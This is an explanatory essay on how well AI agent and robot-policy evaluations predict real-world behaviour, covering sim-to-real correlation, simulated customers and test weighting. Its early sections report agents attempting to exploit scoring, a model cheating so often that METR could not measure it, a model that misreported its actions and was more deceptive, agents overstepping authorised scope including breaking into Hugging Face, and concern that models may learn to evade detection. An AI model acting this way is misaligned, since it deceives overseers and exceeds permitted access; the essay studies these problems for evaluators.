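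Exploits don't always raise the score. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 software tasks that keep agents busy for hours. On 15 of them, at least one run included an attempt to exploit the scoring, but no exploit earned any reward. The scores were not inflated, but nobody could have detected the attempts from the scores alone. Attempts used only 5% to 45% as much text as honest runs on the same task, so agents had a shorter alternative to doing the work.

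### One set of runs, three scores

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length here means how long the task would take a person, not how long the model can keep running.

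Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the evaluation used over 100 coding tasks, which would take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software.

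| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

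Each rule relies on an assumption that can't be tested with the data. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may not have tried. Counting it as a success assumes the model could have. Dropping the attempts isn't neutral either. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

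The right rule also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For a customer who needs working software, a run that only fooled the scorer is a failure. Someone assessing how dangerous a model could be wants to know what it can do when it tries, and counting cheating as failure may understate that. METR concluded partly from other benchmark results that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond its competitors'. Some of those results came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

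### Tests that reject correct work

Scoring errors can also make an agent look worse than it is, as the faulty τ-bench tasks did. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with tests that decide whether a model's fix is correct. Software engineers had already reviewed the set to remove bad tasks. The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the tests were limiting progress.

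OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
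| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a programmer who solves the problem but picks another name fails. The 59.4% covers only problems that were difficult for o3, not the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If agents could solve none of those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, barely above the best result at the time.

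A model that has memorised the original fix can pass an overly strict test that a skilled programmer might fail, and OpenAI found signs of such memorisation. The problems come from public code that developers also use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one it recalled release notes that revealed an unstated requirement. All three frontier models that OpenAI probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI concluded that further gains in the score increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting it.

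Robustness tests can have the same fault, which is partly why Knott's team dropped Overcooked situations with more than one reasonable response. A failed test is strong evidence of bad behaviour only if someone has checked that the behaviour the test requires is the only acceptable one.

### A release that targeted tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human help, after internal tests of its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But Jain said it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling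 users what work it had done.

The Wall Street Journal first reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did worse in two safety evaluations, and sometimes misreported its actions. The report didn't name the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

These accounts give no test scores and no record of the model's reward during training. They show that behaviour tests outweighed an improvement elsewhere, but not that rising reward caused the bad behaviour. The two changes might be linked because an agent that gives up less often has more opportunities to overstep its limits, but that is a guess.

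OpenAI did publish figures for a related test when it launched the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It had built the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the rate of overstepping at 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. An ordinary success rate can't show this difference, because a model can fail an impossible task whether or not it stays within bounds.

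A behaviour test can itself become a proxy if developers keep choosing models that pass it. METR raised a similar concern in its June post, saying that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off.

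## How well each metric predicts behaviour in use

Developers use evaluations to predict which agent will do best in use and how often it will succeed. An evaluation can predict which agent will do best without predicting its success rate accurately. If every agent succeeds 20 percentage points less often with real users than in simulation, the best agent in simulation is still the best in use, but a developer who needs an 80% success rate may deploy an agent that reached 80% in simulation and reaches only 60% with real users. Researchers can test what a metric predicts by running the same agents in both settings and comparing the scores.

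### Robot navigation in a room and in its simulated copy

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation agents in a laboratory room and in a simulated copy made from 3D scans. Each agent had to drive a small wheeled robot around cardboard obstacles to a given point. Every agent made 45 runs on the real robot, with three attempts at each of five routes in each of three obstacle layouts. The real runs took 40.5 hours in total, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

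To measure how well simulation predicted reality, the researchers used the ordinary Pearson correlation, which they call the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient:

SRCC = Σ (s(i) − S)(r(i) − R) / √[Σ (s(i) − S)² · Σ (r(i) − R)²]

Here s(i) and r(i) are agent i's scores in simulation and on the robot, and S and R are their averages over all nine agents. The result is 1 if real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and close to 0 if they have no linear relation. Adding 20 points to every simulated score doesn't change the result, so a high correlation doesn't show whether the simulated success rates are right.

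Under the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a navigation contest run entirely in simulation, the correlation between agents' success rates in simulation and on a real robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. SPL, a second score that gives less credit for reaching the goal by a longer route, had a correlation of 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in the opposite order in reality.

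One cause was the way the simulator handled collisions. An agent that hit a wall slid along it, and the simulator counted only the straight-line distance between the start and end of the slide. Agents learned to use this to cut corners, as if driving through the wall. A real robot stops when it bumps into something, so the simulated score was a faulty proxy for real-world performance.

The researchers then tried the simulator with and without sliding, and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. They kept the combination with the highest correlation, no sliding and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success rate and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. The table gives SPL for three of the agents.

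| Agent | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, trained without sliding | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth estimated from camera, trained with sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The first agent was the best of the nine on the robot. It also came first in both versions of the simulator, but its lead was only 0.01 in the version with sliding, so a developer could easily have chosen one of the other two.

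The correlations after tuning are probably somewhat too high. Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that best fitted nine agents and then measured the fit on the same nine, so part of the improvement may be luck. There is an independent reason to switch off sliding, since real robots don't slide, but not to remove the random error, since real motors are imprecise. They suspect that their model of that error was inaccurate.

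### Ranking robot policies and predicting their success rates

Many newer robot policies turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. To test them without a robot, researchers use physics simulators or world models, which are networks that generate the video a robot's cameras would record after each action. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used a world model to evaluate eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on a two-armed robot. The policies' ranking in the generated videos was accurate, but their success rates were lower than on the real robot.

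To score the ranking, they used a measure called mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) · Σ max |R(i) − R(j)|

R(i) is policy i's real success rate. For each policy i, we find every policy j that simulation ranks on the wrong side of it and take the largest gap between R(i) and R(j), or zero if there are no such policies. The measure is the average of these values. Suppose three policies really succeed 70%, 60% and 58% of the time. If simulation swaps the last two, the measure is (0 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.3 percentage points. If it reverses the whole order, the measure is (12 + 10 + 12)/3, or about 11.3 points. The measure therefore gives little weight to confusing two policies that are almost equally good, which suits a developer who only wants to avoid choosing a bad one.

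Other studies also found that simulation ranked policies well but predicted their success rates unreliably. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policies on two tasks, both on the robot and in a simulated reconstruction of the scene. Simulated and real results had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulation ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, but it underestimated success by 7 to 14 points in all but one case. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly too high. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that its baseline world models often overestimated success. Since the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for it without some real trials of the same kind.

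Simulation can also help researchers choose when to stop training. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) followed a toy-packing policy through training. The policy's success rate peaked after 5,000 iterations and fell sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot.

The highest correlations tend to come from papers that introduce the simulator they are testing. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report 0.989 for their own world model. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators with real trials of five policies, under changes to lighting, layout, instructions and objects. The average correlations were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.989 because the policies faced altered conditions, but they are a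 better guide to what a developer can expect from an existing simulator in robustness tests.

All these results are less certain because they rest on small numbers of policies. A random ranking of three policies is correct one time in six, and a random ranking of five has a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with the true one about 12% of the time.

Simulation can also get even the ranking of policies wrong when it misjudges some much more than others. *WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to a policy's actions, which made them unlike the actions in the world model's training data. The world model then greatly overestimated the policy's success, compared with a conventional simulator. Such errors favour the policies whose actions differ most from the training data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar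 policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw, as the wall-sliding agents did.

### Unsafe behaviour recurs, but its frequency doesn't carry over

How well simulation predicts reality also depends on which behaviour the evaluator counts. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave robot policies household tasks with separate safety rules, such as not knocking over nearby objects. They tested three policies on two tasks under normal and altered conditions, and ran each of the 12 combinations 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real arm.

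| Measure | Correlation between simulated and real rates |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Task success without breaking a safety rule | 0.88 |
| Safety violations | 0.09 |

The simulated violation rate did not help predict the rate on the real arm, but the violations looked similar in both settings. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the arm.

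The measurements may explain part of the low correlation. With 30 runs, the standard error of a rate can be as high as 9 percentage points. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a person judged the real violations while a program judged the simulated ones. But the simulated and real success rates agreed well despite the same small samples and imperfectly matched scenes.

Choromanski and colleagues also used their simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. They edited hazards into pictures of the scene, generated videos of what the policy would do, and then used props to recreate some of the scenes where it failed. In the videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block next to the hand. It also closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close the laptop. Both failures happened again in the tests with props. This kind of search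 can show that a failure is possible, but it gives no estimate of how often the failure would occur in a home, because the researchers chose the scenes for their hazards.

A world model can also predict the right success rate but simulate the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and checked whether policies failed at the same stages of a task as in the reference results. All seven matched poorly, including the one that best predicted overall success. A developer who used the world models' videos to decide what to fix could work on the wrong part of the task.

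### Simulated customers and real ones

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in the benchmark's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

Most of the general-purpose models were easier to serve than people because they gave all the details at once, stayed polite and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Doing well with such customers doesn't show that an agent can get missing information from an impatient one.

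More capable language models were not reliably more realistic when playing customers. Changing the instructions didn't easily fix this. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people had. Some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that testing with simulated customers can make an agent's success rate either lower or higher than it is with people. They ran each of τ-bench's shopping tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from none to five. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. The average with people in the United States was 45.2%, but the differences were larger within some groups of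 tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never solved with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on those it had solved three times out of five.

The researchers therefore averaged the size of the error at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ w(i) · |h(i) − s(i)|

Here h(i) and s(i) are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at level i, and w(i) is that level's share of the human conversations. Every error counts as positive, so overestimates can't cancel underestimates. The result was 15.1 percentage points, about three times the difference between the two averages.

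Some of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers picked them. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row in about a third of cases, so some tasks with no successes were probably easier than they looked. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% as easily, although three tasks per level is a small sample.

Switching the language model that played the customer also raised the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A difference of that size between two agents would be weak evidence that one is better if their developers had used different simulated customers.

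The agent's success rate also varied with people's dialect. It was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. The simulated customers were the same for both groups, so testing with them couldn't have shown the difference.

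In both studies, participants acted out a written goal. Customers with their own money at stake may be more persistent or less patient, so these experiments are closer to real use than a simulation is, but they don't fully reproduce it. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

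### When robustness tests mislead

A robustness test predicts behaviour in use only if its difficulties resemble those that users bring. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked this for image recognition in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some tests used artificial changes, such as added noise, blur or simulated fog, and others used unaltered photographs from new sources.

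More accurate classifiers tend to do better on every test, so the researchers separated robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve to the results of ordinary classifiers, which gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted images, β(x), for a classifier with accuracy x on the standard ones. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this expectation:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

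For example, suppose one classifier scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary classifiers with those standard scores typically get 70% and 82% on the shifted images, respectively, the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −6. The second is still more accurate on both sets, by 10 points on the standard images and 1 point on the shifted ones.

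Classifiers' effective robustness to artificial image changes barely predicted their effective robustness to natural ones. On ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, the correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar changes, and −0.05 for tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Several classifiers did very well on the artificial tests but gained little or nothing on the new photographs. Only training on much larger and more varied sets of images helped across several natural changes, and it didn't always work.

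A later study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), appears to contradict this. It found a very strong correlation between performance on artificially degraded images and on ACDC, a collection of street scenes in real bad weather and at night. But it seems to have compared raw performance, and a model that is more accurate in general can score higher on both tests. Artificial fog also resembles real fog more than it resembles a new set of ordinary photographs. Both results can be right, because artificial tests may help a developer choose between models for bad weather and still be poor evidence that a training method has made a model robust in general.

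#### The wrong cases and the wrong weights

Tests collected from one agent's failures can be hard mainly for that agent. To build ImageNet-A, researchers kept only photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set. Among more accurate classifiers, each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Fast progress on such a test may therefore show only that newer models make different mistakes. The same could happen with the Overcooked tests that Knott's team wrote after watching its own agents fail.

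How much each change reduces performance also matters. In real trials of the five robot policies in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most. The study rescaled each policy's results so that the least damaging change scored 0 and the most damaging scored 1, then averaged the scores across policies.

| Setting | Appearance | Layout | Instructions | New objects |
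|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM simulator | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena simulator | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER simulator | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not tested |

A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would work on layout first, even though new objects were the bigger problem. REALM came closest to the real-world pattern and also ranked the policies most accurately. The real-world figures come from only five runs for each combination of policy, task and type of change.

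A test suite with the right kinds of alteration can still mislead if it applies each at only one strength. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of image classifiers can change as the same alteration grows stronger, and a single average over all strengths hides this.

#### One required answer, and agents that do nothing

τ-bench's database check accepts only one final state, but the participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful. They also judged a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

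Customers can also misjudge the agent. They may be satisfied because it broke the company's rules, or unhappy because it correctly refused a refund. Errors in the benchmark's answer key add to the disagreement between its scores and customer satisfaction. But when several outcomes are reasonable, a benchmark that accepts only one will understate how well the agent serves people.

A safety test can pass an agent that does nothing. Peng and colleagues tested robot policies in simulation without extra training. The policies followed the safety rules in 78% to 83% of runs but completed the task in less than 2%. In at least half of the safe runs, the robot never touched a relevant object.

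| SmolVLA, one of the policies | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, share of all runs | 16.8% | 37.3% |

SmolVLA looks more dangerous by this number after the extra training because it handled objects far more often. Among the runs in which it did so, the share with a violation fell. A developer who wants to improve the policy needs this rate per attempt, but the total matters more to the owner of the kitchen.

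#### Training to the test

A robustness test also loses value once developers train for it. Some of the classifiers that excelled on artificial changes had been trained on similar ones, and retrained Go programs that could beat a known attack still lost to new opponents. But some training can make a test more informative, as the robot simulators show. After a small amount of training on REALM's own data, the average rank correlation between simulated and real results rose from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because the policies had adapted to the simulator's unfamiliar graphics. According to the study, too much of this training may fit a policy to fixed movements, so that the test no longer measures how well it copes with change.

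### What deployment data leave open

Results from real use avoid the problem of imitation, but they depend on the agent that produced them. If customers learn that an agent can't handle complicated refunds, they will phone instead, and requests for such refunds will be rare in the agent's records. The records therefore understate how many such requests a better agent would receive. They also don't show what another agent would have done with the same customers, unless the developer assigns customers to agents at random.

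Random assignment takes many customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 7.84 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

conversations. For success rates of 80% and 85%, this is about 900 per agent. At the six minutes per run in Kadian's laboratory, 900 robot runs would take 90 hours for each agent.

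Comparing agents that rarely fail takes far more uses. If one agent fails seriously once in 1,000 uses and another once in 2,000, the formula gives about 47,000 uses of each. Collecting that evidence would mean about 47 serious failures with the first agent and 24 with the second. If such failures injure people, a developer would have to rely on tests, even if perfect deployment data could be collected.

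### Weighting test categories by frequency in use

Deployment data are often better at showing how common each kind of situation is than at comparing agents. A developer can combine these frequencies with test scores. The earlier two-agent example had one type of edge case and a single break-even frequency. With three kinds of situation, which agent does better depends on how common each kind is.

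Suppose two customer-service agents, C and D, have the following hypothetical success rates.

| Kind of request | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 90% |
| Missing information | 70% | 80% |
| Forbidden by company policy | 40% | 75% |
| Average with equal weights | 68.3% | 81.7% |

With equal weights, D leads by 13 points. But equal weights describe a company in which a third of all customers ask for something forbidden. If 90% of requests are routine, 8% lack information and 2% are forbidden, C's expected success rate is

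0.90 × 95 + 0.08 × 70 + 0.02 × 40 = 91.9%

and D's is 88.9%. C is now the better choice by three points. The next table changes the mix.

| Routine / missing information / forbidden | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 8% / 2% | 91.9% | 88.9% |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| 75% / 18% / 7% | 86.7% | 87.2% |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 84.5% | 86.5% |

The preferred agent changes between the second and third rows. If m is the share of requests with missing information and f the share of forbidden ones, D's lead in percentage points is

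10m + 35f − 5(1 − m − f) = 15m + 40f − 5

D is better when this is positive, which means 3m + 8f is more than 1. The developer therefore doesn't need exact frequencies. With the first mix, 3m + 8f is 0.40, so moderate errors in the estimates wouldn't change the choice. With the second it is 0.85, which is close enough to 1 that a busy season could reverse the choice.

Errors in the test scores also matter. If each score came from 50 tests, the standard error of C's three-point lead in the first mix would be almost 5 points. Nearly all of that error would come from the routine requests, because they have 90% of the weight. A suite of mostly unusual cases measures those cases well but may leave the weighted average too uncertain to use. An evaluator can estimate the weighted average most precisely by dividing the tests among categories in proportion to w · √(p(1 − p)), where w is the category's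 frequency and p is the agent's success rate there.

As in the two-agent example, the choice of agent can change if some failures are worse than others. If one failure on a forbidden request is as bad as ten other failures, D's weighted lead becomes 15m + 355f − 5, which is positive even for the first mix.

### When to set a minimum for each category

A weighted average lets strength in one category make up for weakness in another. This makes sense when the failures are similar in kind and affect the same people. For example, a shop that loses a few minutes of staff time on each failure has good reason to minimise the total time lost.

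Averaging makes less sense when some groups of users face more failures than others. If 90% of an agent's users spoke Standard American English and 10% spoke African American Vernacular English, the success rates from Seshadri and colleagues would average 49.5%, barely below the 50.6% for the first group alone. The average would not show how much worse the agent served the second group. A minimum standard for each group would reveal the gap, however small the group.

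Minimum scores are also useful when no number of successes can offset a failure, such as an injury or a deleted record, and when nobody knows how often each kind of request will occur. If the developer in the example requires at least 70% in every category, D passes and C fails, whatever the mix of requests. A minimum for safety should be paired with one for completing the task, because otherwise an agent that never does anything will pass.

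The method also has drawbacks. An agent that scores 99%, 99% and 69% in three categories fails a 70% standard, while one that scores 71% in all three passes, even though most users would be better off with the first. The developer also has to justify the threshold, which is easier if it is based on a legal duty or the performance of the staff who do the work now.

An agent is more likely to fail a category by chance when it is tested on more of them. If its true success rate is 75%, it has a 16% chance of scoring below a 70% standard on 50 tests. If it has to pass three such categories, it will fail at least one 41% of the time, and with 20 categories, 97% of the time. A developer can reduce these chance failures by running more tests per category, or by rejecting an agent only when its score is clearly below the standard. For dangerous failures, it is safer to pass an agent only when its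 score is clearly above the standard.

A developer can also combine the two methods by first rejecting every agent that falls short in a category where failure is unacceptable, and then choosing among the rest by an average weighted by use. In the example, a minimum of 70% for forbidden requests alone would rule out C. If C's developers raised that score from 40% to 72% without changing its other scores, C would pass, and its weighted average with the first mix of requests would be 92.5%, compared with 88.9% for D.
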